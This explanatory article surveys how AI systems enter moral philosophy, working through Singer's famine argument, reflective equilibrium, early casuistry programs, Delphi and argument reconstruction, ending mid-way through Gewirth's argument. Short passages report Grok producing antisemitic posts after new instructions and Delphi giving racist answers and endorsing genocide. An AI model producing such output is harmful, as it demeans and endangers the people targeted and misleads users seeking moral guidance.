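# Using AI systems to advance moral philosophy and reflection

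## What moral inquiry involves and where AI systems enter it

Moral philosophy, or ethics, is the study of how people ought to act and why. Because no instrument measures rightness, philosophers work with arguments, judgments about particular cases, and general principles. Much of their work is finding conflicts among these and deciding what to give up. Since the early 2020s they have also had language models, AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to continue a text, then train further to answer requests. A language model can summarise what people have written on a question, set out the premises of an argument, propose a counterexample or draft a whole article. Whether any of that improves moral thinking depends on what moral thinking involves. The much-debated question of how much rich people owe to distant people in need gives a fair picture of it.

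### One moral question, worked through

By November 1971, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million people from East Bengal as destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. That month the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, arguing that people in rich countries were wrong to give so little.

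The best-known step in moral inquiry is the thought experiment, an imagined case that a philosopher builds to test a principle or concept. In one, you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning in it. Wading in to save the child will muddy your clothes. Nearly everyone says at once that you must do it. This verdict is a moral intuition, a judgment about a case that seems right before anyone has given an argument for it. When Peter Singer puts the case to students in his ethics course and asks about their ruined shoes and late arrival at work, they dismiss these concerns.

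Singer moves from the case to a moral principle, a general claim about what makes acts right or wrong. In its strong form, anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. A weaker form covers only very bad things and demands only sacrifices that have no moral significance. Neither form makes the duty depend on how far away the victim is or how many other people could help, and Singer defends both omissions. He says nearness once made it easier to help well, but relief organisations can now direct aid to Bengal almost as effectively as to the next street. He also argues that nobody thinks you may leave the child in the pond because other people are standing there doing nothing.

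Travis Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, sets out the strong version in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. It is bad when people suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to.
3. By donating to aid agencies you can prevent such suffering and death at no sacrifice nearly as important.
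4. Therefore, if you do not donate, you are doing something wrong.

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are all true. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Validity depends only on an argument's form, so an argument with true premises can still be invalid. In Singer's example, I reason that if everyone in my position gave £5 the refugees would have enough, that I have no reason to give more than others in my position, and that I therefore need not give more than £5. Singer accepts both premises, but the first describes what would happen if everyone gave £5, and the conclusion leaves out that condition. It follows only that I would owe no more than £5 if everyone else in my position gave that much.

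Timmerman accepts that Singer's main argument is valid, which means that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false. Most philosophers do reject the conclusion, many because they think morality could not demand so much, but finding a conclusion absurd does not refute the argument for it.

Timmerman attacks premise 2 with a case of his own. Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes until she appears at the bank in person. On her way there she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child whom only she can save, and each rescue takes five minutes. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life. Under premise 2, Lisa must keep rescuing children every day until she has little beyond the bare necessities, so she is never permitted to rebuild her life. Timmerman thinks it is clear that on at least one day in the next eighty years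 she may stop the hackers in time to go to the theatre. If so, premise 2 is false and the argument is unsound. He adds that the original pond case misled people because they assumed they would meet a drowning child about once.

Singer's defenders can keep the principle and say that Lisa may not go. Timmerman concedes that impartial consequentialists, who judge acts by their results for everyone counted equally, will say this. Defenders can also dismiss the intuition about Lisa as unreliable, but then the intuition about the pond, which is of the same kind, would be unreliable too. Or they can fall back on the weaker principle and apply it to whole patterns of sacrifice. Lisa may then sometimes go, because a lifetime without any such pleasure is not a trivial sacrifice, even though giving up one theatre ticket is. The revised principle still asks for far more than most people give.

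### Reflective equilibrium

This back-and-forth aims at reflective equilibrium, an agreement between one's judgments and principles reached by revising each in light of the other. The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who described it for logic in the 1950s. On his account, rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other, and when they conflict, we amend whichever we are more willing to give up. John Rawls applied the procedure to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy and says that philosophers use it far more often than they endorse it by name.

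Rawls began from considered judgments, those that people make when they know enough, are neither frightened nor upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Norman Daniels, who developed the method after him, defined a *narrow* equilibrium as a set of considered judgments that a person accepts at a given time, paired with a set of principles that summarizes them concisely (quoted in Holmgren, 2020, *The Wide and Narrow of Reflective Equilibrium*). In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), Daniels argued that a moral theory is almost impossible to justify with only these two layers, unless the judgments have some special authority. A *wide* equilibrium adds a third layer. The person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about psychology, society and what a person is, and may change any of the judgments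 as a result.

Singer's essay illustrates the third layer. Most people judge that giving to famine relief is generous but optional. Singer reports the philosopher J. O. Urmson's suggestion that societies reserve the word "duty" for rules their members could not live together without, such as a ban on killing. Helping foreigners is not such a rule. If Urmson is right, the common judgment may reflect what a society needs to hold together, and someone who learns this has a reason to trust it less. A narrow equilibrium would have kept the judgment. Daniels added the safeguard that a background theory must rest on something other than the judgments it supports, or it lends the principle no new support. If I adopt a theory of duty only because it condemns walking past the pond, that theory is not further evidence that I must wade in.

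Critics object that the method gives back whatever beliefs go into it. Someone with an unshakeable conviction that random killing is a duty could bring all their other beliefs into line with it. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism could likewise follow every procedure of science and reach an absurd result, and few people blame science for that. A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman is harder to answer. It found that the order and wording of cases shifted professional philosophers' verdicts on them, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. A philosopher seeking a wide equilibrium can include that finding among their background theories and correct for it, but only if they know which verdicts were affected. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) has since given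 the procedure a formal model.

Two careful people may also reach different equilibria, and how to interpret that depends on whether there are moral truths. Moral realists hold that there are, and some, such as David Brink, take reflective equilibrium as evidence of what they are. Rawls left the matter open and called the method "a kind of psychology". If there are moral truths, progress means holding more true moral beliefs and fewer false ones, and a whole society could be content with its equilibrium and still be mistaken. If there are none, progress has to mean something people can recognise from their own point of view: fewer contradictions, fewer beliefs that depend on factual errors, views that have been tested against the best objections and more of the alternatives, and perhaps more agreement between people who started far apart. Whether there are moral truths also affects what people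 could hope for from AI. If there are, an AI system might be right about famine relief even if all its users still disagreed with it after full reflection. Otherwise, it is hard to say what its being right would mean.

### How a language model comes to give moral answers

Developers make a language model in two stages. First they run an enormous body of text through it and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well how a text continues. It can then continue an essay defending Singer or one attacking him, but it has no settled way of answering a question. The second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Typically people, or other models following written guidelines, compare or score its answers, and the developers adjust it to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. This stage does much to shape the model's moral answers. The training text contains support for nearly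 every view about what the rich owe the poor, and the scoring helps determine whether a user who asks will usually get a firm verdict, a survey of positions or a polite refusal to take sides. Developers can also steer a finished model with standing instructions that precede every conversation. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre in Indiana, discussed a case involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Human reviewers had curated part of Grok's training data. New standing instructions then told it to presume bias in the established media and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, after which it produced antisemitic posts.

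### Instrument, conversation partner, author

AI systems can play three roles in work like Singer's and Timmerman's, which differ in how much of the judging they leave to the person. An *instrument* carries out a defined task whose result the person can check. *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, an essay on the site of the research group AI Impacts, used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to record the positions in 1,025 philosophical papers. Each position has a definition, a score from −1 (the paper argues against it) to 1 (it argues in favour) and the passage where the stance appears, so a reader who doubts an entry can check it. The same technique could sort the replies to Singer by the premise they deny.

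A *conversation partner* raises objections, asks questions or speaks for a view, and the person decides what to make of it. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) reports interviews with 21 professional philosophers, who got little use out of language models in this way because the models had no stable memory or beliefs and showed no curiosity or initiative. The paper proposes three roles for better models (Interlocutor, Monitor and Respondent), all of them kinds of conversation partner. By contrast, Leiter (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, complains that philosophers in some of the best-staffed departments, with two dozen colleagues to talk to, have decided to do philosophy alone in a room with Claude or ChatGPT. His blog post suggests that some philosophers work this way, but it is little evidence of how many.

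An *author* supplies the argument and the conclusion. Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* reports that Douglas Portmore, who edits *Ethics*, has written that AI tools cannot be authors or co-authors of a submission, because authors must be able to take moral and legal responsibility for a paper and a tool cannot. His rule leaves open whether a machine could write a paper worth publishing, and it does not stop a model from taking on the author's role in practice. If a philosopher asks a model for an objection to premise 2, receives the story of Lisa along with a reply and a verdict, and adopts all three, the model has gone from conversation partner to something close to an author.

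### The hope of faster progress

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros (2023), in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, argue that AI could change philosophy about as much as writing did by extending what philosophers can do. To illustrate how much philosophy depends on writing, they ask readers to imagine waking up to find every book, article and notebook gone. Writing freed philosophers from relying on memory and let them respond to the arguments of people long dead.

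Their argument has six premises. Philosophers with suitable AI tools would be much better at finding plausible alternatives to their positions, relevant literature, errors in their reasoning, new ideas, good questions and supporting arguments (P1). People who are better at these tasks are more likely to reach true philosophical beliefs, or at least to get closer to them (P2). Philosophy progresses when philosophers do either (P3). AI will probably be good enough to help within a decade (P4), but the tools will be much less useful unless philosophers help to build them and think about how far to trust them (P5). Philosophers should put effort into a method in proportion to the progress it can bring, at least insofar as they should be doing philosophy at all (P6). They conclude that philosophers should work on such tools now and use them as soon as they exist.

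Clay and Ontiveros describe six kinds of tool. The first three recommend literature and ideas, summarise a field, and record which propositions support which others. Simulation tools would answer questions such as what the moral philosopher Philippa Foot would say about an argument. Formalizing tools would translate ordinary sentences into logic, and reasoning tools would work out the consequences of hundreds of propositions at once. In 2023, they thought GPT-4 could already be used for recommendation and simulation. They expected the first three kinds within ten years, but said only that formalizing and reasoning tools had a good chance of arriving by 2100.

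P2 says that people who get better at spotting plausible alternatives and errors get closer to the truth. The paper makes this nearly true by definition, since an alternative counts as plausible to the extent that it is a contender for the truth, and a flaw counts as an error to the extent that it leads to falsehood. The argument therefore depends mainly on P1, the premise that AI tools would make their users better at spotting both. A tool that turned up alternatives that only looked plausible would leave its user no better off, and possibly worse. In support of P1, the paper describes what the tools would do, but most of them did not yet exist, and it reports no trial of philosophers with and without them. It does acknowledge that philosophers will have to check the tools' output, for example by judging whether one proposition supports another when a tool reports that it does.

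The dispute about moral truth also affects P3. Clay and Ontiveros say that their definition of progress is one of several, and that the others would lead to the same conclusion. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths would have to rewrite P2 and P3 in terms of coherence or answered objections, but the argument might well still work.

In the article, and in the 2021 blog post that first made the case, Clay and Ontiveros assumed that AI would support human philosophers and set aside systems that do philosophy themselves. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) says they placed such systems too far in the future. He is describing his own product, since he and Ontiveros are now building such a system, Pensatura. Justin Weinberg, who runs the philosophy news site Daily Nous and published the piece, doubts the project's premise that philosophy is a supply of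 answers.

Three risks weigh against the hope that AI systems will advance moral inquiry. One is circular reasoning, in which people treat a system's moral views as independent support for human opinion, although the system learnt those views from human opinion. Another is homogenization, in which people express a narrower range of views and arguments because they use similar tools. The third is shared error, in which a widely used model repeats the same mistake to everyone who asks.

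## Deciding a case by comparing it with settled cases

Timmerman tested Singer's principle against an invented case, but people with a practical decision to make often start from cases they already agree about. A doctor who wonders whether to keep a patient's secret may ask if the situation is more like one where silence was clearly right or one where it was clearly wrong. Ethicists call this casuistry, and from the 1990s researchers wrote programs that carried out parts of it. These programs are now history because present language models work quite differently, but in most of them one can still see where people supplied the judgment.

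### Comparing two dilemmas

The medical ethicist Carson Strong set out a casuistic procedure in 1988. You list the principles and duties relevant to the problem, the options, and the morally important ways in which such cases vary. For each option you find a paradigm, a case in which that option would plainly be right, and you see which paradigm your case is closest to. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program for the comparison step, limited to dilemmas about whether to tell the truth.

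Someone had to convert each story into a network before TRUTH-TELLER could process it. The network recorded who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else it would affect, what the teller could do and the reasons for each option. The coder chose relationships from a list of about 80, such as family member or customer. The reasons came from a hierarchy that McLaren and Ashley based on Sissela Bok's book *Lying*, and its four top-level headings were fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

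In one example, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In the other case, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it. The program first matched up the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and Terry's opponents have a right to a game played by the rules. The program paired these reasons because both fall under fairness.

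The program then rated the paired reasons. One reason counted as stronger than another if more was at stake, or if it did better on at least one of four features (trust, duty, altruism, support from a principle) and worse on none. Victor's fairness reason was stronger because lawyers owe their clients more than coaches owe opposing teams. In Terry's favor, Terry could set children an example of honesty, while Victor's motives for honesty included winning the client's future goodwill. The program printed an argument that Victor had the stronger case for telling the truth and another that Terry did, without choosing between them. When McLaren and Ashley paired Victor with Josh, whom a murderer asks for the address of his next victim, the program described the dilemmas as hard to compare because a life was at stake in only one.

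Five ethicists graded the program's output from 1 to 10, as they would grade an undergraduate's short answers. They read its comparisons of twenty randomly chosen pairs of cases, mixed with one comparison by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor, without knowing which were the program's. The program's texts averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, against 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8 for the human ones. Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that the gap is a rough indication at best, since there were only two human texts, on different pairs of cases. Several graders complained that the program did no what-if analysis. It took every fact as fixed, whereas a person would want to know whether Victor could bring in a more experienced colleague.

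McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, took a single dilemma and searched a store of decided cases for precedents and principles that might bear on it, leaving the user to decide the case. The cases came from the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, which publishes its opinions and cites its code in them. The code tells engineers to put public safety first, but that rule settles little without examples of how the board has applied it. SIROCCO first searched quickly for cases with similar facts, then compared more slowly how the facts fitted together. McLaren could check the results against the provisions and precedents that the board had cited.

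### Learning which duty wins

Neither program settled which reason should prevail when reasons conflict. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) tried to derive an answer from expert verdicts. Their first program, Jeremy, used no verdicts. It applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which says that the right act is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. For each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers and adds up the products. An act that is very likely to delight five people and make one miserable scores 5 × (2 × 0.8) − (2 × 0.8) = 6.4, even if making that one person miserable is a serious injustice. Anderson and colleagues rejected the theory because it ignores such injustice and so can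 permit killing one person to save five.

Anderson and colleagues turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, including keeping promises, making amends, doing good and avoiding harm. Each duty binds unless a stronger one overrides it. When two duties conflict, Ross offers only intuition to decide between them, and Anderson and colleagues feared that this would let people rationalise whatever they wanted to do. Their program, W.D., gave each duty a numerical weight, added up the scores for each action, and adjusted the weights when its trainer disagreed with the result.

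The next program, MedEthEx, replaced the weights with rules. It covers one dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score on three duties. The scores for avoiding harm and for benefiting the patient range from −2 to +2. On respect for autonomy, trying again scores −1, while accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of things like pain or irrational fear.

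Suppose a patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medicine.

| | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

MedEthEx learned that one option is better than the other if its differences satisfy any one of these conditions:

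1. Autonomy is at least +3.
2. Avoiding harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.
3. Avoiding harm is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2.
4. Benefit is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2.

Accepting the refusal satisfies condition 1, so the doctor should accept it. Trying again has the opposite differences (+4, +4, −3) and satisfies none of the conditions. If the patient instead refuses because of a false rumour that the antibiotic is unsafe, his refusal is no longer fully autonomous. Accepting it then scores only +1 on autonomy, and the differences for trying again become +4, +4 and −2. These satisfy condition 3, so the doctor should talk to him again. Under this rule, doctors should challenge a refusal only when it is not fully autonomous and the patient stands to suffer some harm or lose a large benefit.

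The program learned this from four cases in which the team was confident of the answer, plus the same four with the options swapped as examples of wrong answers. The technique, inductive logic programming, searches for rules that cover every right answer and no wrong one. The religious refusal was one of the four cases. In another, a cancer patient refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months because he has convinced himself that he is healthy. The team's answer was that the doctor should try again.

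These two cases rule out fixed weights on this scale. Let *a* be the weight of autonomy and *s* the combined weight of the other two duties. The religious refusal requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*s*. In the cancer case, trying again scores 2 points higher on each of the other two duties and 2 points lower on autonomy, so 2*s* must be greater than 2*a*. No positive *a* satisfies both. The team also chose the scale, and one that gave full autonomy a much higher score would remove the contradiction.

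The whole problem contains only 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy), which an ethicist could answer by hand. Anderson and colleagues also take the learned rule as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm is the stronger duty, because the rule challenges a patient's refusal more readily when the refusal risks harm than when it forgoes a benefit. This support is weak, since the verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, and the program could only recover an ordering already in their judgments. The team describes the method as Rawls's reflective equilibrium, but Rawls also allows judgments to be revised to fit principles, and in MedEthEx only the rule changed.

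A doctor who used MedEthEx could see which condition had decided the case and which duty had prevailed. The person answering the program's questions still had to judge whether a refusal was really autonomous, which was the hardest question.

GenEth, which the Andersons published in 2014, no longer needed a fixed list of duties. Its users enter cases along with the right answers, and the program introduces new duties when it needs them to tell the cases apart. The project's website, *Machine Ethics*, describes the general method. Researchers start from cases on which people agree, work out the relevant features and duties, and derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict. They then build the principle into a machine, which can use it to defend its choices. Where ethicists disagree, there are no agreed answers to learn from. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues instead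 that a properly programmed machine may eventually need only one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", that is, to bring about enough of it.

### Verdicts without principles

The Andersons assumed that expert verdicts contain a principle that can be discovered. Moral particularists such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy think that people can judge well without principles, and Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how. Marcello Guarini, another philosopher, tried this in 2005 by training a small network on short descriptions of killing and letting die, each labeled by whether the act was acceptable. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until its outputs match the labels. Guarini never gave the network a principle. It could then classify some new cases, but people could not read any reasons from the connection strengths. Guarini concluded that principles best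 explain how people *re*classify a case when they change their minds.

*Computational Models of Morality* instead wrote principles into logic programs, including the doctrine of double effect, which allows some harms as side effects but forbids causing them as a means to an end. The programs' verdicts on trolley problems, in which saving several people kills another person, matched the verdicts people gave in experiments. The programs could state the rule behind each verdict only because a person had written it in.

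Delphi applied Guarini's approach on a much larger scale. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and anyone could type in an action and get back a phrase such as "It's okay" or "It's rude". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. The researchers took a language model with 11 billion parameters, already tuned for common-sense questions, and trained it on a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments called the Norm Bank. Fewer than 1.7 million of these came directly from people, because the researchers produced many by rewording, negating or recombining existing judgments. Most of the people who made the original judgments were educated white Americans paid to do small online tasks.

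On Norm Bank examples it had not seen, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-3 was 60.2%, or 82.8% after it was given some sample answers, and for GPT-4, released in 2023, it was 79.5% without samples. The comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on the same collection that supplied the test. Training on 0.1% of the data was enough to reach 86.9%, which suggests that the underlying language model contributed much of the skill. Delphi's answers also varied with context. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi judged ignoring a phone call from your boss to be bad, and still bad on workdays, but justifiable if you are in a meeting.

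Users soon found inconsistencies in Delphi's answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for your children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* found that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Some visitors got racist answers and endorsements of genocide, and within days the institute added a disclaimer to the site.

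Jiang and colleagues later tested for such failures systematically by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences, most often those about poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. Changing "have" to "should have" cut this to 0.2%, so the model had probably treated some statements of rights as descriptions of the world. Retraining on judgments of about 78,000 queries from the public site roughly halved both figures.

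Delphi's developers also built a hybrid that breaks an action into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each part and on paraphrases of the whole. It adds verdicts from hand-written rules, such as not killing and not causing pain, based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. It then discards verdicts that contradict the rest and takes a majority vote. This raised accuracy on morally extreme queries by 3.7% and lowered it on the Norm Bank by 2.0%. The hybrid also restored some of the transparency and control that the neural approach had lost, because a person can see which verdicts went into the vote and correct a rule.

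The main criticism of Delphi was that it averaged crowdworkers' opinions and presented the result as a ruling. Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts its participants' judgments without the researchers endorsing them, and that it is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They also argue that learning from many people's verdicts lets researchers impose fewer of their own values. The claim that Delphi is descriptive fits the journal article better than the original website, which, according to Carnegie Council, its makers billed as a "moral machine". Learning from many people limits the researchers' influence only up to a point, because they still make value judgments when they choose whom to ask and which of those people's biases to correct.

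Jiang and colleagues trace their method to a 1951 paper in which Rawls proposed looking for patterns in people's moral judgments. But Rawls wanted considered judgments, and even a large number of quick labels on sentence fragments may not qualify.

### How present language models differ

A current language model can read Victor's story as ordinary prose, without anyone first coding it into scores, then pick out the features that seem to matter and suggest precedents. If the user adds that a senior colleague could help, the model can reconsider, which is the what-if analysis that TRUTH-TELLER's graders found missing. The model's moral answers come from its training text and post-training rather than a single bank of verdicts like Delphi's, so the human judgments behind them are much harder to find.

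MedEthEx and language models also differ in how they explain their verdicts. MedEthEx recommended accepting the religious refusal because of condition 1, and would not have done so without it. A language model's stated reason is more generated text, and it may have little to do with what produced the verdict. The two designs could be combined by having a language model propose the three scores for a refusal and then applying the MedEthEx conditions to them. A doctor could then dispute a score of +2 for autonomy before any recommendation appeared.

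## Laying out a moral argument and checking its steps

Essays on ethics seldom set out their arguments step by step, so a reader who wants to dispute one usually has to reconstruct its argument first. In what philosophers call argument reconstruction, the reader restates the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, then checks whether the conclusion follows. An argument map is a diagram or record of the result, together with the objections to it. Language models can draft reconstructions and maps in seconds, and older kinds of software can check part of the work.

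### Taking an argument apart

Singer argues in his famine essay that people who buy new clothes to look well dressed meet no important need. If they kept wearing their old clothes and gave the money to famine relief, they would sacrifice nothing significant and would prevent another person from starving. He concludes that they ought to give the money away.

A reader starts with the conclusion, because it determines which of the other sentences matter. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) reports good results from a chain of prompts that begins the same way, with a request for the conclusion alone. The reader then collects the stated premises, adds any that the argument needs but the author left out, and checks whether the conclusion follows. The clothes passage comes out like this:

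1. It is very bad for a person to starve.
2. By giving away the money we would spend on looking well dressed, we can prevent a person from starving.
3. We would sacrifice nothing morally significant by doing so.
4. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
5. Therefore, we ought to give the money away.

Premise 4 is the weak form of Singer's principle, which he states earlier in the essay. Premise 1 is slightly stronger than his opening assumption, which is only that death from hunger is bad. The argument needs the stronger claim because the weak principle covers only very bad things. Singer would surely grant that claim, since he calls the death of the child in the pond a very bad thing.

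The argument also has a small gap before its conclusion. Taken literally, premise 4 requires us to prevent the starvation, while the conclusion requires us to give money. If I could prevent it just as well by campaigning for more government aid, I could obey premise 4 and keep my money. We can close the gap by adding that giving is the only means we have, or by reading "do it" as referring to the gift itself.

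People who supply missing premises try to be charitable, making the argument as strong and plausible as the text allows. Betz and Richardson (2021) point out in *DeepA2* that the strongest argument is often not the one closest to the text, so the same passage can have several legitimate reconstructions. In their example, a passage claims that destroying human embryos is unethical because intentionally killing innocent human beings is wrong. One reconstruction adds the premise that a human embryo is an innocent human being. Another adds only that if killing innocent human beings is wrong, then so is killing an embryo. Both are valid, and in both, nearly all of the dispute is over the added premise. Both also drop the word "intentionally", which matters to anyone who thinks intended harms are worse than merely foreseen ones.

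The last step is to match each objection to the premise, inference or conclusion it applies to. Someone who thinks that aid never reaches the hungry is attacking premise 2. Someone who thinks that dressing well is part of a good life is attacking premise 3. When Singer complains about the £5 argument, he is attacking an inference. Someone who protests that nobody condemns people for buying clothes is attacking only the conclusion, and Singer answers that the conclusion stands until someone rejects the principle or finds a fault in the reasoning.

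Keeping track of this matters most when an author offers two versions of a premise, as Singer does. His strong principle implies the weak one, so an objection that refutes the weak principle refutes both, while an objection to the strong principle may leave the weak one untouched. The weak principle is easier to accept, but it makes premise 3 harder to establish. Few people think a new coat is morally significant, but many would think a child's piano lessons are. The strong principle would require giving up the lessons too, because they are less important than a life. Singer says his argument needs only the weak version, and the abstract of *Famine, affluence, and morality* (1972) states only that one.

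A language model asked to reconstruct the clothes passage might return this instead:

1. An act is wrong if some alternative would produce a greater balance of happiness over misery.
2. Giving the money to famine relief is an alternative to buying the clothes and would produce a greater balance.
3. Therefore, buying the clothes is wrong.

Singer does not rely on premise 1, although the argument is valid, its conclusion is close to his, and it fits his reputation as a utilitarian. His explanation of a comparable sacrifice includes doing something "wrong in itself", and a utilitarian does not think that any kind of act is wrong in itself. He also says that some forms of utilitarianism would have us all working full time to increase happiness, and that his own position would not always lead to that. Someone who trusted the model's version would think that the usual objections to utilitarianism,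 such as the one about killing one person to save five, refute Singer's argument. A reader can catch the mistake by looking for premise 1 in the essay.

### Maps and attacks

Argdown, a notation that Christian Voigt designed, lets people write argument maps as plain text, which software then turns into diagrams. Square brackets mark a statement and angle brackets mark an argument. A plus sign means that an item supports the one it is indented under, and a minus sign means that it attacks it. Part of the debate about Singer's strong principle looks like this:

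```
[Strong principle]: If we can prevent something bad without
sacrificing anything comparably important, we ought to do it.
  + <Pond>: We must save the drowning child.
    - <Unreliable>: Intuitions about imagined cases mislead us.
  - <Lisa>: She may sometimes go to the theatre.
    - <Unreliable>
```

One argument appears twice in the map, so readers can see at a glance what a defender of Singer gives up by calling the intuition about Lisa unreliable. Argdown also has a symbol for attacks on an inference, and users can write out any argument with numbered premises above a line and the conclusion below it.

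A map does not say which arguments survive. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to calculate this that ignores the content of the arguments. His argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Suppose there are three:

- A: I ought to give more than £5, because giving more would prevent more suffering.
- B: If everyone in my position gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so I need not give more.
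- C: Not everyone will give £5, so B's conclusion does not follow.

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. The most cautious of Dung's methods first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, which here is only C. It then rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, which is B, and accepts every argument whose attackers have all been rejected, which is A. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, which leaves A and C accepted.

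The result holds only for the arguments on the list. If someone adds an unanswered argument D against C, then D is accepted, C is rejected, B is accepted again and A is rejected. If Timmerman's verdict on Lisa and the consequentialist's verdict attack each other, with nothing else on the list, the cautious method accepts neither. Dung's more permissive method looks for the largest sets of arguments that don't attack one another and that counter every attack from outside the set. Here it finds two, one for each side. The calculation is reliable, but whoever specifies the attacks has already decided what counts as a good objection.

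### Training a model to reconstruct arguments

Betz and Richardson trained a small language model, ArgumentAnalyst, on examples they made by taking valid arguments in standard logical forms and filling in everyday vocabulary. A program then turned each argument into a messy text by leaving out premises, adding irrelevant sentences and rephrasing the rest, so every text came with a correct reconstruction.

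The model learned 21 small tasks, such as quoting the reasons in a text, writing out the argument and translating its premises into logical formulas. The researchers could chain these tasks in different ways. One chain imitates a careful reader, who drafts a reconstruction, rereads the text with the draft in mind, and then revises the draft. On texts with unfamiliar vocabulary, a theorem prover found that 72% or 73% of the reconstructions were valid, depending on the chain. For nearly every text, at least one of 16 chains produced a valid argument. The careful-reader chain did best on difficult texts.

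Betz and Richardson trained the model to turn any text into a valid argument, even when the text's argument is bad. Given the £5 argument, a model like this might add the premise that everyone in my position will give £5, which Singer thinks is false. Betz and Richardson suggested that an argument might be fallacious if a model has difficulty making it valid, but predictions based on this were only about 10% better than chance. They also acknowledge that their system cannot check whether an added premise is plausible or whether the author would agree with it.

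*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) uses a much larger model to find missing premises. If someone argues that you should take an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain, the model supplies the rule that connects the two, and other programs translate everything into logic and check the connection. But Feng and Hunter tell the model beforehand whether the claim follows from the premise or contradicts it. The method is useful for showing how someone might defend a step in an argument, but its success is no evidence that the step is a good one, because with enough ingenuity one can find a premise to connect almost any two statements.

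### What a proof checker can settle

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The user supplies definitions, axioms (statements that the program takes as true) and a proof, and the program accepts each step only if it follows by the rules of logic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, used the proof assistant Isabelle on a famous argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth thought that anyone who acts at all must accept, on pain of self-contradiction, that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. In outline:

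1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. So every agent has a right to them.

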